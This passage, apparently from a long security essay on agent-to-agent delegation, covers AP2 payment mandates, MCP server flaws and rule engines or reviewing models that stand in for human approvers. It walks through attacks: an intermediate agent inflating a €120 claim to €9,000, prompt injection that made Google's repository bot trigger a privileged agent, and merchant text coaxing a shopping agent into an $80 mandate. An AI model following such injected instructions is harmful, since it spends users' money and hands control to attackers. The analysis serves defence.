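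None of this eliminates the chance of a successful attack, so the retailer also has to limit what an attacker can gain from one. OpenClaw recommends first deciding who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and finally assuming that someone can manipulate the model. If the refund tool can pay only the card that bought the table, and no more than the table's price, an attacker who manipulates the model gets a refund for one table, and only if the attacker holds that card.

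## A chain of agents: whether the last one can know what the first was allowed to ask

A refund tool that can pay only the original card protects the retailer no matter who is asking. Many other actions are acceptable only from certain people, so the serving agent has to check whose authority a request carries. This is harder when the request has passed through several agents. Suppose agent A, working for a user, asks agent B for help, and B calls agent C. C can verify only B, just as the retailer can verify only the shopper's assistant. It can't verify whether the user authorised the action or whether B changed the request.

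A clerk at C's company could phone the user, but an unattended agent has to decide from whatever the request contains.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, Norwegian University of Science and Technology, 2026) tests its own design for adding evidence of the original permission to A2A requests. The design rejected 14 of 15 prepared attacks. But in a separate test, a dishonest agent in the middle of the chain raised a claim from €120 to €9,000, and the last agent accepted it.

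### A medical claim and three layers of evidence

The experiment uses an invented claim for medical costs. A reimbursement client sends a request to the patient's agent, which calls the hospital's agent. The hospital's agent validates the claim and calls the insurer's agent, which decides whether to pay. All four participants know this path in advance, so no agent has to find or choose another.

The patient's agent writes the authorisation, which states a maximum amount, a beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action. The insurer's agent must then check that the hospital's agent really sent the request and that the request stays within the authorisation. It needs both checks because a sender who has logged in may still ask for something the authorisation doesn't allow, and a thief may have copied a genuine authorisation.

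The researchers started with a plain A2A workflow and added one layer at a time, which gave them four configurations to compare.

| Configuration | Median processing time | Size of the data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| With signed caller context | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| With authorisation evidence as well | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| With a signature on each request as well | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

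The caller context describes the agent making the current call. It uses Secure Passport, an A2A extension that lets a caller attach structured information about itself. The hospital's agent lists the claim, the patient, the result of its validation and the agent that called it. Secure Passport makes a signature optional, but the researchers require one. The insurer's agent can therefore verify that the hospital's agent made these statements, but not that they are true.

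The authorisation evidence is a record that travels along the whole chain. It identifies where the workflow began, lists the agents on the path, and includes an issue time, an expiry time and a single-use number. It also contains a hash of the authorisation, a short value that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. The insurer's agent hashes the authorisation it has received and compares the result with the hash in the record. An attacker could defeat this check by replacing both the authorisation and the hash, so the record is protected with an HMAC, a code computed from the record and a secret key. Every component that creates or checks the evidence has this key, so it can recompute the code and see whether it matches.

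The request signature covers a single hop, and each sender creates a new one. It binds the sender, the receiver, the time, another single-use number, the text of the message and the important attached data, including the caller context and the authorisation evidence. It is a public-key signature, like the one on a signed Agent Card, so the sender does not share its private key with anyone.

Separate single-use numbers for the request and the authorisation stop the hospital's agent from reusing an authorisation that the insurer has already paid. The hospital's agent could write and sign a new request with a fresh number, but the insurer's agent would reject it because the attached authorisation's number had already been used.

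The software also checks that the layers agree. For example, the agent that signed the request must be the one that the caller context describes. If any required check fails, the receiving agent neither acts on the request nor forwards it. These checks run before the agent's application logic, so a persuasive message can't make the agent skip them.

### Fifteen attacks and what the checks cost

The authorisation evidence stopped nine of the 14 attacks, including attempts to insert an unexpected agent, redirect the request, and reuse an old authorisation. The request signature stopped the other five, including an impostor and an altered message. The total somewhat overstates the variety of the attacks, because the same hash comparison, applied to five different fields, caught five of the first nine. The caller context didn't decide any of the results. Software first checks the request signature,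 which already covers the caller context, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the caller context contributes on its own.

Donno and colleagues repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the software rejected all 500 attempts. It also accepted all 400 honest requests. They caution that these results don't estimate how often the design would catch other attacks, because the same code usually gives the same answer to the same input.

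The full set of checks took 5.11 ms, though the slowest 5% of runs took more than 13 ms. These times exclude the network, but a language model's reply often takes seconds, so processing time is a poor reason to leave the checks out. Managing the keys would probably be a greater burden for an operator. The researchers installed each agent's public key by hand and did not describe how to distribute, replace or revoke keys.

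They also kept the lists of used numbers in each program's memory, which a restart clears. An insurer's agent that restarted would lose its record of the authorisations it had accepted, and a repeated claim could succeed if its authorisation hadn't expired. Two copies of the agent running side by side could also each pay the same claim. The researchers make no claims about these cases. An operator would need a shared database that marks an authorisation as used in the same step that accepts it.

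### The scope that widened along the path

In the one attack that succeeded, the researchers changed the scope that the patient's agent passed to the hospital's agent, adding permission to approve reimbursements. A patient presumably can't approve her own claim, so her agent had no such permission to pass on. The software accepted the change because it didn't compare each scope with the one before it. It checked only that the right agents appeared in the right order and that the path ended at the insurer.

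This test covered only the path check. In the complete design, an outsider who changed the scope would also need the secret key to produce a matching HMAC. The missing comparison still matters when the agent making the change has the key, or when a careless developer requests a broad scope for convenience.

The rule the design lacks is that each scope must fit inside the one before it:

Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ

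Security researchers use the term attenuation for the rule that an agent may narrow the permission it passes on but not widen it. If the patient's agent authorises a claim of up to €120 for one treatment by the end of June, the hospital's agent may pass on permission for €90 or set an earlier deadline, but it may not pass on permission for €121. If every agent follows the rule, the last permission stays within the original one, however many agents lie between. The insurer's agent therefore only has to compare each permission with the one before it, provided it receives all of them and can trust that they are genuine.

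Software can easily compare amounts and dates. Treatments are harder to compare, because whether "knee rehabilitation" fits inside "physiotherapy" depends on a coding system that both the hospital and the insurer have to follow. When the software can't determine whether one scope fits inside another, it should reject the request.

Narrowing can also delay honest agents, because an agent that receives too small a scope can't enlarge it and has to go back to whoever granted it. If the treatment turns out to cost €135 and the scope doesn't cover that, the claim may have to wait until the patient wakes up.

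### How €120 became €9,000

For the separate test, Donno and colleagues assumed that the hospital's agent was dishonest. They gave it only its own signing key and the shared HMAC key, which the design already required it to have to add its entry to the path.

The hospital's agent changed the maximum amount from €120 to €9,000 and recomputed the hash of the authorisation. It added its usual entry to the path, which produced a new HMAC over the whole record, and then signed a new request in its own name. The request passed every check, including the insurer's own application checks.

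The HMAC worked correctly. An agent checks an HMAC by computing it again, so any agent that can check one can also create one. The patient's agent and the hospital's agent have the same key, so a valid code shows only that someone with that key produced the record. It can't show who produced it or whether the amount is the one the patient's agent wrote. A stronger algorithm or a longer key wouldn't change this.

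The patient's agent had signed its request to the hospital's agent with its own key, and that signature covered the authorisation for €120. But the design creates a new signature at each hop and doesn't forward the earlier ones, so the insurer's agent received the hospital's signature on €9,000 and couldn't see the patient's signature on €120.

### What the originator's signature would add

One fix is for the patient's agent to sign the authorisation with its private key, and for every later agent to forward that signature unchanged. The insurer's agent could verify it with the public key, which can't create signatures. If the hospital's agent changed €120 to €9,000 in the authorisation, the signature would no longer match.

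The hospital's agent would add its own signed statement of what it is passing on, for example a claim for €90. The insurer's agent would then check both signatures and confirm that €90 fits within €120.

The last agent needs to both verify signatures and compare scopes. If it compared scopes but relied on the shared key, the hospital's agent could change the original entry to €9,000 as well, and the comparison would pass. If it verified signatures but never compared scopes, it would find genuine statements from the patient's agent for €120 and the hospital's agent for €9,000, and it might pay the larger sum.

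Donno and colleagues mention two existing designs that enforce narrowing. In Lineage, the server that guards the resource controls the chain and rejects a scope that grows. Macaroons, a credential format from 2014, use HMACs but avoid the problem with the shared key. The insurer would issue the patient's agent a credential with a code computed from a key that only the insurer has. Anyone holding the credential could add a restriction, such as a limit of €120, by using the current code as the key to compute a new one and passing on only the new code. Later holders could add restrictions but couldn't recover an earlier code to remove one. Macaroons suit a claim that starts and ends with the same insurer, but are less suitable when the authority comes from somebody else. The chain of codes also doesn't identify who added each restriction.

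Even a perfect chain would begin with the patient's agent, not the patient. In the experiment, that agent writes the authorisation, and the record's only entry for the step from user to agent is one the researchers call "symbolic". If a prompt injection led the agent to authorise €9,000, the agent would sign the wrong amount and every later check would succeed. A signature made with a key the patient controls would be better evidence, which is the idea behind signed purchase mandates.

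The signatures also would not show that the treatment took place, though the patient's €120 limit would cap what the hospital could gain by lying.

### Token exchange, sender-bound tokens and SAGA

Several existing mechanisms solve part of this problem. With OAuth Token Exchange, an agent that needs a new token to call the next service sends its current one to an authorisation server, which issues the new one. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for her, which the insurer should prefer, or it can make the agent look like the user. Since the server issues every token, the hospital's agent couldn't write itself a larger permission. But the patient, the hospital and the insurer would all have to trust the server, and someone would have to configure it to refuse wider scopes, both of which are fairly easy to arrange inside one company.

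A sender-bound token works only for a caller that can prove it has a particular private key, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it. DPoP, an OAuth standard, is one way to bind a token. Binding wouldn't have stopped the hospital's agent, which misused credentials it was entitled to use.

SAGA, a 2026 security architecture for agents, registers them, lets them find one another securely and controls which pairs may communicate. It could keep an unknown agent from contacting the insurer. But according to the comparison by Donno and colleagues, it does not establish the originator's authority or delegation across several hops, so it would still let the hospital's agent contact the insurer with its altered claim.

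These mechanisms could work together, with a server attesting to the origin, bound tokens preventing theft and a registry controlling contact. None of them by itself ensures that each scope stays within the previous one. The Agent Passport System is the most complete entry in the researchers' comparison and covers every function they list, including narrowing. However, the proposal is unfinished, and its connection to A2A is still experimental.

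### The bot that called a more powerful agent

Google's public code repository for its Agent Development Kit for Python had a chain of two agents in which the second trusted the account of the first. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes the problem. Lisichkin works at Pillar Security and was one of the researchers who reported the Gemini CLI flaws.

An agent with few tools read new pull requests from the public and could comment on and label them. More powerful agents followed instructions in comments, but only from trusted accounts, such as a maintainer's. Google had given the first agent an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so its comments counted as trusted.

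An outsider could therefore write a pull request description that led the public-facing agent to post a comment, and that comment would start the privileged agent with the outsider's instructions. Lisichkin's early attempts failed because the operator had told the model to follow the project's contribution guidelines. The model complied when he presented the comment as a routine step in those guidelines.

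The privileged agent's software confirmed that a collaborator had posted the comment. The insurer's agent accepted the hospital's genuine signature on a false amount. Both mistakenly treated the last sender's identity as evidence of what the originator was allowed to ask.

Lisichkin ran the chain in a copy of Google's setup, so Pillar Security overstates a little when it calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production environment. The weakness in the configuration was real, however, and another researcher had already made the live public-facing agent post injected text.

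The privileged agent could run any shell command. Its token let it edit other people's comments, approve changes and dismiss requests for review, but not add code to the repository. In Lisichkin's scenario, an attacker would submit malicious code and then fabricate a record showing that a maintainer had asked for an automated review and the code had passed. A real maintainer would still have had to merge the code.

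Google decided in July that the report didn't qualify for a reward, because the attack required a maintainer to act and Google doesn't pay for attacks that depend on deceiving people. It still hardened the repository and credited the finding. Google was right that the flaw alone wouldn't have put malicious code into the product. But the maintainer would have judged the code partly on comments and reviews that the attacker could forge, so that human check is weaker than Google suggested.

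Within days of the discovery, Google added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed issues from the public, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account requested it. The analysing agent again used the collaborator's account, so it could request a fix itself. This time the privileged agent's environment contained the bot's long-lived access token and a key to a Google Cloud project. The main restriction on that agent was a list of two permitted programs, one of which could start others, as in Flowise.

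Lisichkin reported this on 5 June, and by 2 July the affected jobs were gone from the repository. Google said the impact was smaller than it looked, because code from the public repository went through a further internal review. Lisichkin says he couldn't determine whether the token allowed its holder to change the main code. The internal review wouldn't have protected the cloud key, though, and Google confirmed this key gave access to its Vertex AI service.

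A signature on each request wouldn't have helped, because the bot really did post the comment. A rule that scope can only narrow as a request passes from agent to agent would have stopped both attacks. A stranger who opens a pull request is entitled to have an agent read and label it, but not to start a privileged agent. To apply the rule, ordinary software would have to record that the bot's comment came from its work on a stranger's pull request, because the model can't reliably track this. It would have been simpler for Google to give the bot an account that can't start privileged agents. Lisichkin recommends separate, narrow identities for agents, and a control between them that "a prompt injection can't forge".

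### Protocol pivoting and whether it is anything new

In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, the independent researcher Syed (2026) calls attacks that move from one agent protocol to another "protocol pivoting." In his example, an agent reads an injected instruction and uses an MCP tool to reach an internal service. It then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the task because it came from the first. The second agent then negotiates with an outside company in the first agent's name. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint, also describes the opposite route, in which a malicious agent enters through A2A and gains access to MCP tools.

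Securing each connection separately doesn't protect the whole route, as the draft says. But its claim that MCP has no binding security requirements is too strong, since the standard's rules for tool calls include several.

The evidence from real systems is narrower than the theory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations have repaired MCP servers after the same researcher notified them: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Each server had a server-side request forgery flaw, meaning it accepted an address from an agent and sent a request there without checking where the address led. Whoever influenced the agent could therefore reach internal systems closed to outsiders.

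JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content. One checked the address against a list of permitted sites, and the other fetched anything. A flaw in Google's software for connecting agents to databases received a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. According to the researcher, five US federal MCP servers still had open findings in October.

Syed had predicted in May that teams with no code or owner in common would make this mistake independently. The five repairs support his prediction, but nobody can estimate how common the flaw is without knowing how many servers he examined. The repairs don't demonstrate protocol pivoting, because an attacker could exploit each flaw through one agent and one MCP server, without an A2A task. Syed calls movement between protocols an area for further analysis.

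Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He is right about how the attack starts, and the term "confused deputy" already covers most of what happens next.

But the same article points out that the receiving agent may follow an instruction from a colleague's agent that it would have refused from the attacker directly. An operator who thinks only of prompt injection will probably concentrate on making the model that reads outside text more resistant. That reduces the number of bad requests, but the agents behind it will still obey the ones that get through. To protect those agents, the operator has to give each delegated task no more authority than the person or document that triggered it.

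Forged addresses need a different fix, one that doesn't depend on identifying anyone. Syed recommends that an MCP server check the actual destination at the moment it connects, including after any redirect, and that the operating system block connections the server has no reason to make. If the retailer's order-lookup server can reach only the order database, no agent can use it to attack the payroll system, whatever authority the agent claims.

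## Agent Payments Protocol: permission signed before the human leaves

The insurer's agent accepted a claim for €9,000 because it never received the approval the patient had signed, which was for only €120. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, avoids this problem for purchases. A buyer signs limits before she leaves, and her shopping agent has to present them with each order. The shop and the payment company can then check the order against those limits while she is away.

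The first version of AP2 focused on buyers who were present, and the current version, 0.2, added support for absent buyers. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", so developers must treat every language model as a potential attacker. AP2 is therefore designed to limit what a deceived agent can spend.

### Five roles and two mandates

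The shopping agent finds products, fills a cart and places the order. The merchant supplies the cart and delivers the goods. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases a payment credential for the order, and the merchant's payment processor charges it. The trusted surface is a screen where the buyer reads and approves the terms. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, forbids a language model in this role and allows one in the other four, but ordinary code must do all the checking. One company can fill several roles, so the shopping agent's operator may also run the trusted surface that limits the agent.

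An order needs two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the buyer has authorised her agent to buy. The payment mandate shows the credential provider and the payment processor how much the agent may pay, to whom, and from which card or account. An open mandate sets limits for a cart that doesn't exist yet, while a closed mandate covers one finished cart. The merchant signs the finished cart, and both closed mandates contain a hash of it, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart.

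| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| When she approves | At checkout, once the cart is final | Before the agent starts shopping |
| What she approves | The exact items and sum | Limits on items, sellers, sum and dates |
| Who signs the open mandates | Nobody, because there are none | The trusted surface, on her behalf |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The trusted surface, on her behalf | The shopping agent, with its own key |
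| What the merchant can verify | The mandate matches the cart it signed | The same, and the cart is within her limits |
| What the payment side can verify | The payment matches her approval and belongs to that cart | The payment belongs to that cart and is within her limits |

An open mandate is also bound to the agent's key, in the same way as a sender-bound token.

AP2 permits two ways of signing on the buyer's behalf. In the first, she holds a digital credential from an outside issuer, and the trusted surface signs with the credential's key. In the second, the company that provides the agent shows her the terms and signs with its own key. The second is easier to arrange, but the signature only proves that the company claims she agreed, which is weak evidence if her dispute is with that company.

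### Two tickets before Friday

Suppose a user tells her agent on Monday to buy two concert tickets before Friday for at most €150 in total. The agent drafts the open mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to her. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable ticket identifiers, a quantity of two, and the venue's box office as the only merchant. The payment mandate sets a maximum of €150 and a last payment date of Thursday, and it allows payment only to the box office and only with her debit card. She confirms with her fingerprint and closes the app.

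Tickets go on sale on Wednesday. The agent fills a cart, the box office signs it, and the agent writes and signs closed mandates for that cart. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and releases a payment credential. The agent then sends this credential and the checkout mandates to the box office. If the checks by the box office and its payment processor pass, the processor takes the payment and both return signed receipts.

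| Later request | Result | Deciding limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed tickets, €148, Wednesday | Accepted | None broken |
| Two listed tickets, €156 with fees | Payment side rejects | Maximum sum |
| Three listed tickets, €140 | Merchant rejects | Quantity |
| Two listed tickets and ticket insurance, €149 | Merchant rejects | Every item must be on the list |
| The same tickets from a reseller, €148 | Payment side rejects, even if the reseller skips its own check | Permitted payee |
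| Two listed tickets, €148, Friday | Payment side rejects | Last payment date |
| Any order signed with another agent's key | Both reject | The agent's key |

Only the merchant checks the items and the quantity, because the payment side normally receives a hash of the cart and not its contents. A dishonest box office could accept the order for three tickets, and the €140 payment would go through. If the buyer noticed and complained, the signed cart would prove the mismatch.

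Many bad purchases satisfy every limit. The agent could pay €148 for tickets that the same box office sells for €90 an hour later. The seats might be far apart or behind a pillar if the identifiers describe a price category instead of a seat. If the buyer's friend fell ill on Tuesday, the agent would still buy his ticket on Wednesday unless the buyer canceled the task. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage active mandates and that each mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

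Google's example is harder to express. A user wants two tickets close to the main stage, bought as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000. AP2's standard limits cover items, sellers, sums, dates, means of payment and repetition, but have no field for "close to the main stage". The user could list the tickets for the front sections if the venue has published their identifiers before the sale. Developers can also define new kinds of limit, but a merchant or credential provider must reject any order containing a limit it doesn't recognise. This rule is safe, but it gives users a reason to leave the limit out, because including it could get the order rejected.

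A merchant that can't tell whether a cart fits the limits can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the exact order. If she is asleep, the tickets may sell out before she can approve it.

### Evidence for disputes and a ceiling on losses

A mandate lets a merchant show a card network what the buyer authorised, what the merchant offered and what the agent accepted. Without one, a merchant that receives an order from an agent has only a means of payment and the agent's claim that somebody wanted the goods. PayPal, which supports AP2, argues that this makes the user, the merchant or the issuer accountable, rather than the agent. That is useful because nobody can collect a debt from software. AP2 provides the evidence, but payment networks decide who bears the loss.

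The designers also argue that the signed limits "strictly" bound the worst case, even if an injection leads the agent to a poor choice. An attacker who takes over the ticket agent can't empty the buyer's account, however poorly the model resists manipulation. This is the best argument for AP2, and it applies to a merchant's unattended agent as much as to the buyer's.

The ceiling is less strict than documented, though. A deceived agent could sign two carts of €150 under the same open mandate and submit both before either receipt arrives. AP2 prohibits this, but the rule applies to the shopping agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The credential provider, the network and the payment processor "may" reject overlapping orders but don't have to. The limit on a single payment doesn't help, because each order is within it. To make €150 the real maximum, the credential provider has to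 record that the agent has used the mandate and refuse the next payment.

The documentation is also inconsistent about the maximum sum, which it defines as a whole number of cents but gives as 100.50 in one example. Programs based on different passages could read the same limit as amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

### Forty-eight threats and five demonstrations

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, examined version 0.2 of AP2, which Google had released in April. They divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records, and described five ways to deploy the protocol: single agents on each side, single agents with separate tool servers, teams of agents, a marketplace in front of other sellers, and a tool server that both sides share.

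For each arrangement they asked who might attack, where, with what access and for what purpose. Their model has four kinds of attacker, 11 attack surfaces, 18 capabilities and six goals. It produced 48 threats:

| What the attack corrupts | Threats |
|---|---|
| The information and terms behind a mandate | 10 |
| The attribution of a signature or decision | 9 |
| The software, services or identities that AP2 relies on | 13 |
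| The link between an approval and the transaction | 9 |
| The record of who was responsible | 7 |

The analysis assumes that the cryptography is sound and that developers implement AP2's signature rules correctly, so none of the attacks forges a signature.

To rank the threats, the researchers averaged a conventional severity score with a score for features of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use. Both run from 0 to 10. They multiplied the average by 0.97 because they had demonstrated the attacks only in tests:

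Risk = 0.97 × (conventional score + agent score) / 2

Feeding an agent false information before signing scores 0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2, or 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. Eight threats reach that threshold in at least one arrangement. Reusing a mandate has a higher conventional score, 8.9, but its agent score is only 4.0 with single agents and 5.0 with teams. Its risk is therefore medium, at 6.3 for single agents and 6.7 for teams. A flaw with the worst possible conventional score and no agent features would score below 5. Because the ranking partly measures how much an attack involves AI, it is a poor reason to postpone work on reused mandates. Eight independent raters reproduced the severity bands in 111 of 120 ratings, which shows that people can apply the formula consistently but doesn't establish that the formula is right.

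Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system. Their five demonstrations cover all eight high-risk threats.

### The camera that cost $80

In the first demonstration, a user asks her agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. One part of the shopping agent compares the proposed mandates with her request and raises an alarm if they differ. An earlier change to its prompt lets it accept differences that the circumstances seem to justify.

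A malicious merchant claims in its catalogue that buying a $50 camera may require a spending limit of up to $80 and that the payee will be determined at checkout. Its quote tool returns a matching price range and no payee. The agent drafts a mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money, and the comparison detects no problem. The trusted surface shows the buyer both terms and the merchant's explanation, and she approves them. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

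Aviv and colleagues propose moving the comparison into fixed code outside the model and recording every change to a prompt as a new software release. Text from a merchant could supply a price but could never be used to justify a higher limit. The trusted surface would display the exact maximum, warn that the payee is unrestricted, and reject any maximum above the user's own limit.

That last check works only if the trusted surface has her correct limit. If the shopping agent supplies the limit, a manipulated agent can report $80 instead of $50. She would have to enter the $50 on the trusted surface herself, which takes a few seconds and keeps the agent out of the step where its mistakes would do the most harm.

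### Unsigned data and careless services

The other four demonstrations don't depend on persuading a model. The researchers classify only two of the eight high-risk threats as dependent on model behaviour, and both are part of the camera attack.

The weakness that comes closest to a flaw in the signed objects involves fraud signals. A fraudster with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent, which falsely reports that the payment is low-risk and that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. In Google's sample software, the agent can write these claims into data that accompanies the payment mandate, and nobody checks where they came from. The credential provider and the payment processor then skip the check that might have stopped the fraud. The fix is to accept such claims only if an authorised source, such as the trusted surface, has signed them. The agent's signature wouldn't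 be enough, because the fraudster controls the agent.

Another attack happens before anyone signs a mandate. When the shopping agent searches for a merchant, the attacker replies with an Agent Card that contains a near-copy of AP2's official identifier. The agent checks the identifier loosely, accepts the card and falls back to version 0.1, which lacks protections against reused mandates. Requiring an exact match and refusing to fall back would prevent this.

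The remaining two attacks turn a credential provider into a confused deputy. In one, a merchant on a shared platform requests payment credentials using a reference to another merchant's transaction. The provider looks up the reference without checking which merchant it belongs to, and returns the payment token of the other merchant's customer. In the other, a competitor's tool has nearly the same name as a legitimate one and receives some of its requests, including live transaction identifiers. The competitor uses these identifiers to call functions reserved for the credential provider, which accepts the calls because they arrive over a legitimate connection. The fixes are to record which merchant owns each token, tie each tool name to one server, and check the caller's identity and role on every call.

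An operator has to assign these problems to different people. The protocol's developers can extend signatures to the fraud signals, and the platform's engineers can fix its access checks. Neither repair would stop a merchant from persuading an agent to make a bad choice within valid limits. Aviv and colleagues cite earlier work on version 0.1 in which prompt injection skewed a shopping agent's product rankings and leaked user data despite the signed mandates.

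The researchers also built a scanner that checks source code against fixed rules, uses a model to compare how the different roles describe the same transaction, and attacks a temporary copy of the system. Using all three methods, it found 14 of 18 threats across four arrangements: 4 of 5 with separate tool servers, 3 of 5 with teams of agents, 1 of 2 in the marketplace, and all 6 with a shared tool server. Each method missed at least one threat that another found.

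The threats it missed included false information before signing in a team of agents, which is central to the camera attack. A clean report therefore wouldn't show that an agent is safe from a persuasive merchant. The researchers planted the threats in their own test system and left measuring the rate of false alarms in real deployments to future work.

### Consent to the terms

The camera buyer's signature proves that she accepted a maximum of $80, not that she wanted to pay that much for a $50 camera. In a dispute, the merchant could use the signature against her. The record would contain the terms she approved but not necessarily the catalogue text that led her agent to propose them. Aviv and colleagues want future protocols to bind such information to the mandate. This would help an investigator reconstruct the deception, but only after the merchant had been paid.

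Tighter terms leave less room for abuse but make the mandate less useful. If the concert tickets normally cost €90, a limit of €90 prevents a dishonest box office from overcharging, but the purchase fails if a booking fee adds €4. A limit of €150 makes the purchase more likely to succeed but lets the box office overcharge by up to €60. If the buyer also allows any seller, she could lose the whole €150 to a fake shop that delivers nothing. Better cryptography can't remove this trade-off, because a buyer who knew the exact seats, seller and price in advance would have little need for an agent that chooses.

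Ant International's Agentic Mobile Protocol is meant to cover part of the remaining loss. Launched in April 2026, it includes a money-back guarantee for merchants against risks specific to agents, according to The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa*. A guarantee can in principle pay out when every signature was valid and the purchase still went wrong. But this one protects merchants, so the buyer with a pillar in front of her seat may get nothing.

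For the furniture retailer, a mandate can prove that the shopper authorised her agent to pay €240 for a table, so it replaces her click on "buy". It doesn't replace the employee's click on "refund", because it can't establish that the retailer should pay the money back. The retailer still needs its own limits on refunds.

### More support than use

More than 60 firms backed AP2 at its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, and working groups there are continuing to develop the specification.

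Evidence of actual use is harder to find. In late August 2026 the documentation still described version 0.2, and its sample agents simulated payment companies and moved no real money. PayPal has written about how it could apply AP2, and the payment company Worldline describes the protocol to its merchants in *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, but neither shows that agents are buying things while the customers are absent.

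PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. If so, the retailer will receive some orders with AP2 mandates, some with evidence from another scheme, and some with none. It has to decide in advance which of these its agent may accept at night, or an attacker will choose the scheme with the weakest checks.

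## Permission rules and reviewing models in place of the human approver

A buyer's signed mandate doesn't establish whether the retailer should pay a refund, so the retailer needs its own software to decide when no employee is available. One option is a rule engine, which compares each tool call with conditions written in advance. Another is a second language model that reviews each action before the first model's software carries it out. Both make mistakes, as human approvers do.

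### How closely people look at what they approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a long time asked users by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, or 97%, according to its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect approver would accept nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

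Human testers refused only 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's reviewing model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and let through only six that testers had refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. An employee who approves a few refunds a day may well be more careful, but these figures don't cover that case. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an operator shouldn't judge an automated approver against a human who reads every request.

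People look more closely at some requests than others. The same Claude Code users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan covers a whole job in one readable request, so an operator will probably get better answers from staff by asking them less often and covering more of the job each time.

### Writing and enforcing a rule

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a rule engine that sits between an agent and its tools. A tool call has a name and a set of arguments, such as a sum and an account, so ordinary software can check it without having to interpret any prose. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions, which can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern of text. In simplified notation, a rule for the retailer might be:

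`allow issue_refund when 0 < amount and amount ≤ 50 and destination == "original card"`

When the model calls the refund tool, the engine first checks whether any rule forbids the call. If none does, the engine looks for a rule that allows the call. If it finds none, it blocks the call.

A refund of €35 to the original card passes. The €240 refund for the cracked table fails on the amount, and €35 to a new bank account fails on the destination. The first condition blocks a refund of minus €500, which some payment systems might treat as a charge. If the retailer also forbids refunds on a list of disputed orders, the engine blocks even the €35 refund when the order is on the list. The engine never reads the complaint, so its wording can't change the result.

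After blocking a call, Progent by default returns an error message so that the agent can try something else. It can also stop the agent or ask a person.

Writing rules by hand for every task is a lot of work, so Progent can have a language model write them. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks her agent to do whatever Alice's email lists. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for recent emails to be summarized in a post on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and a deceived model might propose adding the tool for sending email.

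Before a change takes effect, an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether logical conditions are consistent with each other, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The insurer's agent needed the same narrowing rule for scopes. Any other change is an expansion and requires approval. In tests, only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions.

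The solver can prove that a policy has expanded to permit more than before, but it can't determine whether the expansion is justified. In the example, Alice's legitimate list and the theft of the inbox both require an expansion. With no human to review each one, an operator can either deny all expansions, which prevents the agent from finishing Alice's list, or approve them all and lose the guarantee.

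### A caller who writes the rules

Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so they let the model derive the first policy from the user's request. When an agent serves remote callers, the caller writes that request, so a caller who asks for a €5,000 refund is in effect asking for a policy that allows one.

Progent addresses this with a generic policy, which the operator writes by hand and the engine checks first. If that policy neither explicitly allows nor explicitly forbids a call, the engine checks the policy that the model wrote. Suppose the retailer's generic policy contains only the rule above. A €5,000 refund doesn't satisfy the rule, so the engine turns to the model's policy, which is based on the caller's own request. The Progent paper claims that the two policies together never allow more than the generic policy does alone, but its published algorithm ensures only that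 explicit prohibitions hold.

The retailer therefore needs a second rule that forbids refunds above €50 or to any other destination. It could also leave out the model-written rules, which seems better for an agent with one job and a few tools.

### Good results on easy tasks

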